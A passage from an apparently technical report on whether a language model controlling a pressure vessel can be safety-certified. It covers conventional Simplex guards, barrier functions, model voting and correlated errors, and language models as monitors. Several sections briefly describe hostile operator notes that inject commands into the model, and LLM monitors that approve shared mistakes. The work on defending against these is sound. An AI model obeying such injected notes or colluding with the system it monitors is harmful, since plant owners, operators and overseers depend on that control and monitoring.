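The owner can reduce this risk fairly easily. The test notes should go through the same software as real ones, with the same prompt, and testers can mix them into the daily stream so that nothing marks them as tests. Using a small model trained only for this task also helps, because it has had less chance to learn what a benchmark looks like. Neither measure proves that the model treats both kinds of notes alike. But for a two-word answer, the remaining doubt is mostly whether the test notes resemble real ones, a problem testers have anyway.

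### A model that reads only numbers

The owner could avoid most of the exposure to manipulation by giving the model no free text. Conventional software would insert the sensor values into a fixed sentence, so the model would never read text written by outsiders. An attacker would have to falsify the sensor readings, and there are familiar defences against that, such as range checks and a second sensor. The attacker might still choose false readings that deceive the model, but could manipulate only a few numbers rather than write arbitrary text.

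That removes most of the reason for using a language model. For numerical inputs, a small network is faster and much easier to verify. The agencies' overview of AI in industry mostly lists predictive models that work on measurements near the equipment, and some modern controllers already run small ones to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. Language models typically appear in the business networks, possibly working on data exported from the plant.

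As a compromise, operators could fill in a form that offers ten symptoms, ten locations and three degrees of severity. That makes 300 possible combinations and leaves no room for hostile instructions. Engineers could agree on the right response to each combination and store the responses in a table. But operators couldn't use the form to report a strange observation that nobody had thought to list, and the owner wanted a language model to handle those cases.

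## Can a conventional guard carry the certificate in the model's place?

The owner of the vessel could certify a simpler, conventionally engineered guard instead of the model. The guard protects the vessel from the model's mistakes by limiting, overriding or replacing the model's output. The integrity level applies to the guard, and the model gets no safety credit. Certification then requires proof only that the vessel stays safe when the model is wrong.

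Using a guard also changes the model's job from deciding whether a note describes a dangerous leak to acting as the ordinary controller. The model adjusts the outlet valve, perhaps taking operators' notes and the production plan into account, while the guard monitors the pressure.

Engineers have already built guards around human pilots, whom no software standard can certify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and it takes over only when that path comes too close to the terrain. It always recovers by rolling the wings level and then pulling up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than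 ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and the same design works if the pilot is a computer.

### A simple back-up controller

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to 1998. A Simplex system has an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The safety controller can be crude because it only has to keep the equipment safe, which on the vessel means closing the inlet valve.

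The hard part is choosing when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which are within all the limits, from recoverable states, in which the safety controller can still keep the equipment within those limits. The decision module has to switch while the state is recoverable. To find the switching point, engineers often multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks and subtract the result from the limit.

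Suppose the vessel's pressure must never exceed 2.8 bar and can rise by at most 0.05 bar a second. The guard reads its sensor once a second, and the inlet valve takes two seconds to close, so the pressure can rise by another 0.15 bar before the valve shuts. The sensor may also read 0.05 bar too low. The guard must therefore start closing the valve when the sensor reads 2.8 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 2.6 bar, a threshold that doesn't depend on how the model works.

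The calculation depends on the plant. If the owner later fits a larger inlet pipe that lets the pressure rise twice as fast, the pressure could reach 2.95 bar before the valve closes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) stresses that engineers must design the switching rule for each use case, so a supplier cannot sell one guard that suits every plant.

Designers also need a rule for returning control. If the guard hands back control as soon as the pressure falls to 2.59 bar, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the back-up keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS waits until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. For the vessel, the simplest condition is that an operator finds the cause and reopens the valve.

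Finally, Simplex needs a safe state that the back-up can reach. A car can stop and a vessel's inlet can close, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its back-up may have to keep it circling in clear airspace.

### Limits on the output

A safety cage leaves the model in control but restricts what it can do. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 describes a version in which a conventional function calculates an acceptable range for the current input and cuts off any output outside it. On the vessel, it could stop the model from closing the outlet valve more than halfway while the pressure is above 2.4 bar.

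Fixed limits work poorly for equipment with momentum, because a state can be within every limit and already be lost. A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet. To stop in time, it must satisfy:

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

Here v is its speed, a the strongest braking it can achieve, and d the distance to the wall. With braking of 5 metres per second squared and 40 metres to the wall, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. At 21 metres per second, no command can prevent the crash, however strict the guard is.

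A barrier function builds this reasoning into the limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, h could be 2ad − v². The guard then allows only commands for which:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the equipment may approach the edge. For the vessel, h could be 2.6 minus the pressure. With α at 0.1 per second, the pressure may rise by at most 0.05 bar per second at 2.1 bar, by 0.01 at 2.5 bar, and not at all at 2.6. If the model's command would exceed the limit, the guard substitutes the closest permitted one. *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes this kind of filter as the core mechanism for correcting a language model's commands before they reach the equipment.

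The method needs equations for how the equipment responds to each command. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guard needs up-to-date measurements with known uncertainty, a corrective action that is physically possible, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no solution. For complicated equipment, engineers may be able to prove safety for only a small part of the region that is actually safe. TR 5469 says that the proven regions are typically conservative, and that barrier functions do not actively steer the equipment back towards safety. It suggests using barrier functions to detect when a conventional controller should take over, which combines them with Simplex.

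### Checks on the input

A guard can also check the model's input. It could switch to the back-up whenever the input looks unlike the training data, because tests reveal little about how the model behaves on such data.

Recognising unfamiliar input is difficult. According to TR 5469, simple limits are unlikely to find the gaps in training data with many variables. For example, the data may include cold days and high pressures, but never both together. Statistical methods can detect some of these combinations, but a change too small to look unusual can still cause a deep network to give a wrong answer. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

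The operators' notes are even harder to check, since a note can describe a new kind of leak in ordinary words. Input checks can reduce how often the model makes mistakes, but the model can still produce a dangerous output from an input that passes them, so they cannot carry the certificate without a guard on the output or the equipment.

### Keeping the guard separate

A Simplex system protects the equipment only while the safety controller and the decision module are both running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes one of them. A language model that shares their computer could cause the same problem by using up the memory. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that avoids this by moving both parts to a dedicated chip.

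Shared sensors are just as dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the planner it supervises if both use the same corrupted camera stream. On the vessel, if the model and the guard share a pressure sensor that sticks at 2.0 bar, the model may keep the outlet valve nearly closed, and the guard won't act because the reading stays below its 2.6 bar limit. The guard therefore needs its own sensor, processor, power supply and valve, and the model must have no way to change the limit.

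Full segregation also helps against prompt injection. A hostile note can make the model issue any command, but the guard reads only the pressure. The attacker would have to get past the guard's own security, as with any conventional shutdown system.

Even complete separation leaves the model at usage level C, because its mistakes still determine how often the guard has to act.

### What the aviation standard requires

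ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out requirements for guards. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. The table applies its terms to the vessel:

| Component in F3269 | Job | On the vessel |
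|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the ordinary work, without assurance | The language model |
| Input manager | Rejects invalid data and checks that measurements are consistent with each other | Discards a reading of −3 bar or a jump from 1 to 2 bar in a millisecond |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is about to leave the safe state | Compares the pressure with 2.6 bar |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one source of commands | Disconnects the model's commands |
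| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the system safe | Closes the inlet valve and opens the outlet valve |

Everything in the table except the complex function needs assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the guard's components need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without a guard. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the guard needs level A, the strictest in aviation. The aircraft still needs the same assurance, but the guard moves it to a part for which engineers can provide it.

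Designers must also work out the guard's coverage by listing the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and those in which a recovery function can deal with it. The aircraft may fly only in conditions on both lists. For example, a monitor that detects every dangerous approach to a mountain cannot protect the aircraft at an altitude where the recovery manoeuvre no longer works.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to handle failures of the guard's own components. It also advises against using a guard to make up for a badly designed complex function.

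One aim of the standard is to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would avoid one difficulty of certifying a language model directly. The owner could replace the model every month without repeating 750 tests, as long as the guard's limits and the equipment stayed the same.

F3269 has no special standing for a pressure vessel. The owner would certify the guard under IEC 61508 in the usual way, which is possible because the guard is a conventional program that compares a number with a limit.

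### How dependable the vessel's guard must be

Suppose the model issues 100 commands a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, meaning the vessel would exceed its pressure limit if nothing intervened. That is about 36 unsafe commands a year. The conventional controller caused only one overpressure event in ten years.

A guard that acts 36 times a year is no longer a low-demand function, so its target is a PFH. If the guard fails, the next unsafe command will arrive in about ten days. The calculation therefore treats each dangerous failure of the guard as an overpressure event that only the relief valve can stop:

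required PFH = tolerable frequency ÷ PFD of the relief valve ÷ hours in a year = 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00000023

The guard can be allowed to fail dangerously only about once in 500 years. That rate is in the SIL 2 band, whereas SIL 1 was enough with the conventional controller.

| Controller | Relief valve | Demands on the guard per year | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 0.1 | PFD of 0.02 | SIL 1 |
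| Model, 1 command in 1,000 unsafe | Yes | 36 | PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Model, 1 command in 100 unsafe | Yes | 365 | PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Model, 1 command in 1,000 unsafe | No | 36 | PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The second and third rows have the same target because, on the hourly scale, the target no longer depends on how often the model is wrong. A model that is ten times worse, or that a hostile note has taken over, needs the same SIL 2 guard. The extra demands would still wear out the valve faster, and the designers would have to include that wear in the guard's failure rate.

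The calculation counts one demand on the relief valve for each failure of the guard, which assumes that somebody repairs the guard before the next demand. If the plant kept running with a failed guard, the relief valve would face 36 demands in the following year. With a 1% chance of failure each time, it would have about a 30% chance of failing at least once. The owner should therefore treat any opening of the relief valve as a sign that the guard has failed, and stop the plant.

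A better model could bring the guard back to its original SIL 1 target only if it made no more than one unsafe decision in 365,000 commands. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million commands without an unsafe one, or 30 years of operation, so buying a SIL 2 pressure shutdown is much easier.

The guard also simplifies the requirement to identify the controller's foreseeable dangerous failures. The model can only set the position of one valve, so the analyst can assume that it may send any position at any time, then check that the guard handles every case.

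An assessor might still object that a general-purpose model is Class III, for which TR 5469 lists no adequate methods even at usage level C. The owner could answer that the safety argument does not rely on any property of the model. That answer seems strong, and the technical report recommends guards. But its table does not state whether a guard is enough, so the assessor would have to decide.

### When a guard can do the job

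The vessel is a favourable case because it has three things a guard needs. Its owner can write down the unsafe region as a single number, measure the pressure without the model's help, and close the inlet valve before the pressure becomes dangerous.

When a language model advises patients, a conventional program can enforce a maximum dose for the patient's weight, or reject two drugs that appear together on a list of dangerous combinations. *LabGuard* (2026) uses a similar approach in laboratories, turning written safety rules into software monitors. One monitor stops a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, which would release chlorine gas.

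But suppose the model tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning. The safety of that advice depends on the patient's symptoms and history, including what the patient left out, and no sensor measures it. A guard that could judge the advice would need the same ability as the model, and certifying the guard would be as hard as certifying the model.

The vessel's notes are somewhere in between. If a leak sets off a gas detector, a conventional guard can close the inlet valve regardless of the model's output. If the only evidence is an operator's remark about a strange smell, the guard has nothing to measure. The owner wanted a language model for that second case, so a guard lets the owner use one to run the plant but does not replace the model's judgement about the smell.

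### What a guard costs

A cautious guard can remove the reason for using the model. TR 5469 warns that a system with simple limits may end up behaving like the limiter, "negating the benefit" of machine learning.

The same can happen on the vessel. Suppose the process works best at 2.4 bar and only the model can hold the pressure steady enough to run there. With an inlet valve that takes ten seconds to close instead of two, the pressure could rise by 0.55 bar after the guard acts. The guard would have to trip at 2.2 bar, so the plant could never reach the best operating pressure. The owner would have to buy a faster valve or give up running at 2.4 bar.

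Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports on this trade-off in a project with Hitachi. Researchers at the German institute trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error to move a workpiece without hitting a person. They added several protective measures around the learned controller and ran 10,000 test scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and combining them all worked best. But the guard sometimes stepped in when the controller would have finished safely on its own, so the robot completed fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS considers this loss of productivity acceptable. The controller was not a language model, but the trade-off would be the same with one.

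False alarms can also reduce safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they felt it was necessary, then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. In a lift, by contrast, a door that reopens unnecessarily bothers few people, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on someone.

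A guard also adds parts that can fail and software that can be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a guard if a simple controller could meet the requirements. A simple controller would probably be enough for a vessel that only needs steady pressure.

### Guarded language models in experiments

Researchers have begun to put language models behind guards. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), a model designs physics experiments and writes the code that runs them on an ion-trapping apparatus. A filter checks every call from the model and forwards only approved ones. The design assumes the model may make mistakes or read misleading text in a log, but the researchers do not claim it would withstand a determined attacker.

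The published success rates are good by the standards of AI research. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), one guard for robots cut the rate of unsafe executions from over 90% to below 2.5%. The guard checks the model's plan against rules about the robot's current surroundings and repairs any plan that breaks them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites two more results. AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces, prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases for agents that write code. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of events, achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks.

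These rates are far from what the vessel needs. If a guard let through 2.5% of the model's 36 unsafe commands a year, about one a year would reach the relief valve, whereas the calculation allows one in 500 years. The comparison is rough, because a robot's plan is much harder to check than a pressure, but it shows that a guard can work well in a benchmark and still be unable to hold a SIL.

Perfect compliance also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action and a separate program decides whether the action is eligible. The paper notes that this arrangement does not inherit the guarantees of a verified Simplex system, and that the program is an evaluation tool, not a certified protection layer.

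### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guard can protect a language model agent, because the information needed to check it becomes available at different times. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a care robot that visits residents:

- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a visit during rest hours.
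- The operational layer checks whether the surroundings are ones in which the robot has approval to act. It might block a room where a medical procedure is under way and impose a speed limit in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer checks the robot's movements continuously, for example with barrier functions.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumptions hold, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer provides the assumption of the next. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

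probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each of the three layers, the result is at least 0.97. The formula adds the three failure probabilities, so it holds even if the failures are related. If the failures overlap, the true result is higher, reaching 0.99 when all three layers always fail together.

A second formula in the paper is meant to account for this overlap by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. It is not a valid lower limit, because it counts a failure of all three layers too many times. In the extreme case above, it gives a lower limit of 1.00, although the true probability is 0.99. An assessor should use the first formula, or the exact one, which multiplies each layer's probability of success given that the earlier layers have succeeded.

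The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. The figures in the paper's example are illustrative. If three layers equally shared the 0.004 failure probability allowed for the vessel's logic, each could fail on 0.0013 of demands and would need about 2,250 failure-free tests. An agent's steps depend on its earlier ones, so they do not count as independent tests. Developers would have to estimate the probabilities again after an update to the model. Bensalem and colleagues list these as open problems and do not present the architecture as ready for certification.

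The claim that three layers are always necessary is also stronger for some hazards than for others. The vessel's pressure guard protects against a burst whatever the model outputs, so it needs no user layer. The case for three layers is stronger for the care robot, which can move smoothly and still deliver the wrong medicine.

### Taking the model out of operation

A model can be useful in a plant without running there. It can produce something in advance that engineers check and install in the model's place.

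*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a partial example of a conventional guard. Its language model suggests new settings for a conventional controller that moves a continuous sheet of material through rollers. Every change must first run safely in a simulation, stay within the operating limits and not make the control worse. These checks are no more reliable than the simulation, but there is time to examine each suggestion, and the model never commands the motors directly.

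The owner could also use the model to find a rule. TR 5469 mentions that a person can sometimes extract knowledge from an AI model and write it as traditional software. For example, a language model might read twenty years of notes from the vessel and find that leaks at the inlet flange usually followed a rapid drop in gas temperature. Engineers could confirm this from the temperature records and write a rule that closes the inlet valve after such a drop. They would specify, code and test the rule like any other SIL 1 software. The rule would contain no weights and read no notes, so the assessor would have no language model to assess.

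The model could also write the program, or a mathematical proof that the program is correct. A small conventional program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. But the proof covers only the property the engineers stated.

A model used in this way is a support tool. IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50716 divide such tools into three classes, and the draft railway amendment from iTeh Standards notes that AI can be part of tools in any of them:

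| Class | What the tool can do to the software | Example with a language model | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing, because its output does not contribute to the program | Tidying up meeting notes | No special evidence |
| T2 | Overlook an error, but not create one | Writing test cases | Why the tool is suitable, what it might miss, and how they would notice |
| T3 | Put an error into the program | Writing the shutdown code | The same, plus evidence that the output is correct or that other checks will catch its errors |

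For a T3 tool such as a compiler, developers usually rely on a long record of use and on systematic tests, because hardly anyone reads the machine instructions it produces from source code. A language model has no precise specification to test against, and each new version starts without a record of use. Developers using the model would instead have to check everything it produces.

That is practical because the model writes ordinary source code. People can review it, analyse it with tools, and test it against the specification, as they would a new employee's code. The checks have to be independent, though. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, it could misread the specification the same way twice, and the faulty code would pass. The code also has to be short enough to review. A model can produce 50,000 lines in a day, but if nobody can check them, the owner has to trust the model.

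## Could a model earn safety credit as a voter, a monitor or an adviser?

A conventional guard cannot help when the only sign of a leak is an operator's remark about a smell, so the vessel's owner may still want some safety credit for a model. The model might earn that credit without meeting the whole requirement alone, as one of several models that vote, a monitor that can only stop the plant, or an adviser to the operator. The credit depends largely on whether the model fails when the other protection does.

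### The arithmetic of voting

Two models read every note, each misses 5% of the dangerous ones, and the inlet valve closes if either answers "close". A leak then gets past them only if both miss it:

joint failure probability = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second model also fails on 5% of the notes that the first fails on, and the chance that both fail is 0.25%. That is within the 0.4% allowed for the vessel's logic, although each model alone is far too unreliable. But if the second model fails on 60% of the notes that the first fails on, the chance that both fail is 3%, more than seven times the limit. To meet the limit, that 60% would have to be no more than 8%.

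The voting rule matters too. In the table, each model also answers 1% of harmless notes with "close", and "60% overlap" means that, for any two models, each fails in 60% of the cases where the other fails.

| The valve closes if | Leaks missed, independent failures | Leaks missed, 60% overlap | False closures, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model answers "close" | 5% | 5% | 1% |
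| Either of two does | 0.25% | 3% | 2% |
| Both of two do | 9.75% | 7% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.7% | 3% to 7% | 0.03% |

The last row has a range because the overlap between pairs does not determine how often all three models fail together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 dangerous notes, each model misses 50 and each pair of models has 30 misses in common. If all three miss the same 30, the vote misses 30. But all three might have only 10 misses in common, with each pair sharing another 20. The vote then misses 70 notes, more than the 50 each model misses alone.

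### Programs that fail together

Engineers tried voting between conventional programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. A Swedish railway installation turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

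In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

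Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot the second case. Programs from both universities had the shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain them. They may have occurred because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody.

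Knight and Leveson concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they limited their result to the one application they had tested.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

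Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. However, most of those groups did not depend on diversity. Because 27 of the programs never failed, 10,296 groups contain at least two flawless programs, which always form a correct majority.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

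### Do different models miss the same things?

On the vessel, the models would judge notes rather than write programs, so evidence about their answers is more relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

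That 60% is how often Kim and colleagues found that two models agree when both have failed. The overlap in the voting table is how often the second model fails once the first has, and its value is only an assumption. Two models that can only choose "open" or "close" always agree when both miss a leak, but the owner needs to know how often they both miss it.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of the relevant quantity, which is how often two steps of an AI agent fail together. If each step fails 5% of the time, the correlation measured in the paper means both fail 1.67% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The second step therefore fails in about a third of the cases where the first does. The failures of two separate models might overlap less than those of two steps in one system.

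Adding more models does not remove the overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Voting could not have corrected these errors, because a vote cannot produce a right answer that none of the voters gave. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only about 2% of the problems. Seventeen is a small number, however, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error.

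A majority vote can also discard right answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. The vessel's owner could use the minority's answers by closing the valve whenever any model answers "close", but this would cause many more false closures.

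Buying models from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base models, so developers should measure the overlap and remeasure it after every update. The owner could do this by testing both models together as one system, which would again take 750 dangerous notes without a joint miss. If the owner assumed independence, about 50 successful tests of each model would seem to be enough, and an assessor should be suspicious of an assumption that removes so much of the testing.

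### How carmakers share a requirement

The automotive standard ISO 26262 has a formal method, called ASIL decomposition, for dividing a safety requirement between redundant parts. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe it as splitting the requirement into redundant ones that can each achieve the safety goal independently. The parts can then have lower ASILs than the original requirement.

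ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, and QM (ordinary quality management without special safety requirements) counts as 0. The values of the parts must add up to at least the value of the hazard. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that loses all its brakes if both of its batteries fail. Loss of the rear brakes is ASIL C, which on its own would allow ASIL B for one battery and ASIL A for the other. But loss of all the brakes is ASIL D, so the two values must add up to at least 4, for example with ASIL B for each battery.

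By this arithmetic, a supplier could build an ASIL D function from two language models at ASIL B. The obstacle is that the two models must be independent. According to exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, two parts are independent only if the safety goal can't be violated by a failure that spreads from one to the other or by a single cause that makes both fail. Sari and Reuss explain that if the parts are not independent enough, both keep the original ASIL, so each model would have to meet ASIL D.

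*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, stresses that the method deals with systematic failures and does not lower the requirements for random hardware failures. Mistakes that two models learned from similar text are systematic, so running the models on separate computers would not make them independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to tests of automated driving. Redundancy can reduce the testing needed only if the channels share no failure modes, including identical weaknesses in how they work, or if the statistics account for any shared failure modes.

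The supplier could also assign ASIL D to a conventional channel and QM to the model. That avoids the difficulty, but the conventional channel must then meet the whole requirement by itself.

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building the redundancy into a single model. Separate parts process the camera picture and the distance measurements, then feed a shared internal representation. This could keep a car going when its camera fails, but an error in the shared part would affect every channel. Kirchner and colleagues leave how to verify independence to future work.

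The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 suggests making redundant AI more diverse through measures such as different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. A buyer of two general-purpose models cannot control their training but can give them different evidence. For the vessel, a gas detector and a model that reads notes would make a better pair than two models reading the same note, because an ambiguous sentence cannot affect the detector. Both could still fail if a leak was too small for the detector to register and too small for anyone to describe clearly.

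### A monitor that can only stop the plant

The owner could also restrict the model to being a trip-only monitor, which can close the inlet valve but cannot open it, hold it open or delay the conventional shutdown. The model might read the logs, watch a camera for a vapour cloud, or listen to the radio for someone shouting that gas is escaping.

This one-way authority limits the harm from mistakes. If the model misses a leak, the plant is as protected as it would be without the model. If it reports a leak that isn't there, the plant goes to its safe state. A hostile note can keep the model from acting or cause it to stop production, but it cannot make the model open the valve. The arrangement works less well in a car, because stopping is not always safe.

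False trips can still be a problem. At 20 notes a day, the model reads 7,300 a year. If it wrongly closes the valve for one note in 1,000, the plant has about seven unnecessary shutdowns a year. If real leaks occur once every ten years and the model catches 90% of them, only about one trip in 82 would be genuine, and operators would soon learn to distrust the model.

Restarting a plant also carries risk. If one restart in a hundred causes an overpressure event, the false trips add 0.073 events a year to the existing 0.1. The vessel only just met its target before, so it would now burst too often unless the PFD of its shutdown were reduced from 0.02 to about 0.012. A monitor with no safety credit can therefore increase the risk even though it can only close a valve.

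Missed hazards add no risk only if nobody relies on the monitor. Operators who know that the model reads every note may read them less carefully, and the owner may test equipment less often. Suppose the owner believes that the model immediately detects half of the hidden faults in the pressure sensor. The owner could then test the sensor every two years instead of every year and still claim a PFD of 0.004 for it. If the model actually detects none, the sensor's PFD is 0.008 and the whole shutdown's is 0.024, which is over its limit.

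These differences affect the monitor's usage level under TR 5469:

- The model that checks the pressure sensor is at A2.
- The trip-only monitor is at level C as long as the plant does not need its extra risk reduction.
- If the owner counts on the monitor's trips to reach the target, it moves to A1.

The owner therefore cannot classify the monitor at level C and also claim credit for its trips. A general-purpose model would still be in Class III at any of these levels.

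Little direct evidence shows how well language models work as safety monitors. *Watchdogs and Oracles* proposes using a model to predict what is likely to happen next, for instance that a car will brake because a pedestrian is near a crossing. A conventional monitor would use the prediction to calculate the risk earlier, unless the prediction was unreliable, and would keep control of any intervention. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no tests.

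The closest tests are of models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, which made less accurate models look better than they were. When the judge and another model shared a mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. If the vessel's controller were also a language model, a second model monitoring it could approve its mistakes for the same reason. Under TR 5469, developers may use AI monitors but should consider how independent the monitor is from the system it watches.

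Myklebust and colleagues recommend having a monitor analyse the AI's inputs and outputs and a human supervisor decide what to do. Because the monitor reports to a person, it is an adviser.

### What ordinary controllers and operators can claim

Process plants already take limited credit for controllers and people without a safety integrity level (SIL). Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, the plant must design and manage the control system as the standard requires for safety systems. The consultancy Kenexis discusses the clauses on the factor of 10 in a podcast.

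Operators usually get about the same credit. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says analysts typically assume a 10% chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. They can use a lower figure only if the plant takes exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and monitors and reviews them.

Even the factor of 10 has conditions. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), says the regulator would reject the credit if the operator depends on the control system's sensor and alarm display, uses another layer's valve, or has other demands on their time. The industry guide EEMUA 191 sets stricter conditions for safety-related alarms. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, it calls for each alarm to have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and for training in that response. HSE's *Operator Response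 within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that an alarm function must include a non-automated operator response.

The table applies these conditions to a model that takes the operator's place:

| Condition | Could a model meet it? |
|---|---|
| A sensor and alarm separate from the control system | Yes, if it has its own camera or other source of information |
| A valve that no other layer uses | Yes, if the owner installs a second one |
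| No competing tasks | Yes, on its own computer |
| A simple, obvious and invariant response | Only in part, because closing the valve is simple but deciding when to close it is not |
| Training in the response | Yes, although tests would have to show that the training worked |
| A response that is not automated | No |

A model acting alone therefore cannot use the rule for operators. The rule for control systems fits better, and its factor of 10 corresponds to a PFD of 0.1, just outside the SIL 1 band. Thirty successful tests could demonstrate that figure, if they were representative. A frozen model with its own input, computer and valve could plausibly qualify for this credit.

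If the model could detect overpressure independently of the other layers, crediting it with a factor of 10 would relax the required PFD of the vessel's shutdown from 0.02 to 0.2. That is weaker than SIL 1, so the owner could argue that the vessel no longer needs a certified shutdown. Thirty tests of a language model would then replace all the other evidence required for SIL 1, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for more.

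If the model only advises, the operator still makes the decision, and the analyst has to assess the two together:

operator's failure probability = w × f + (1 − w) × g

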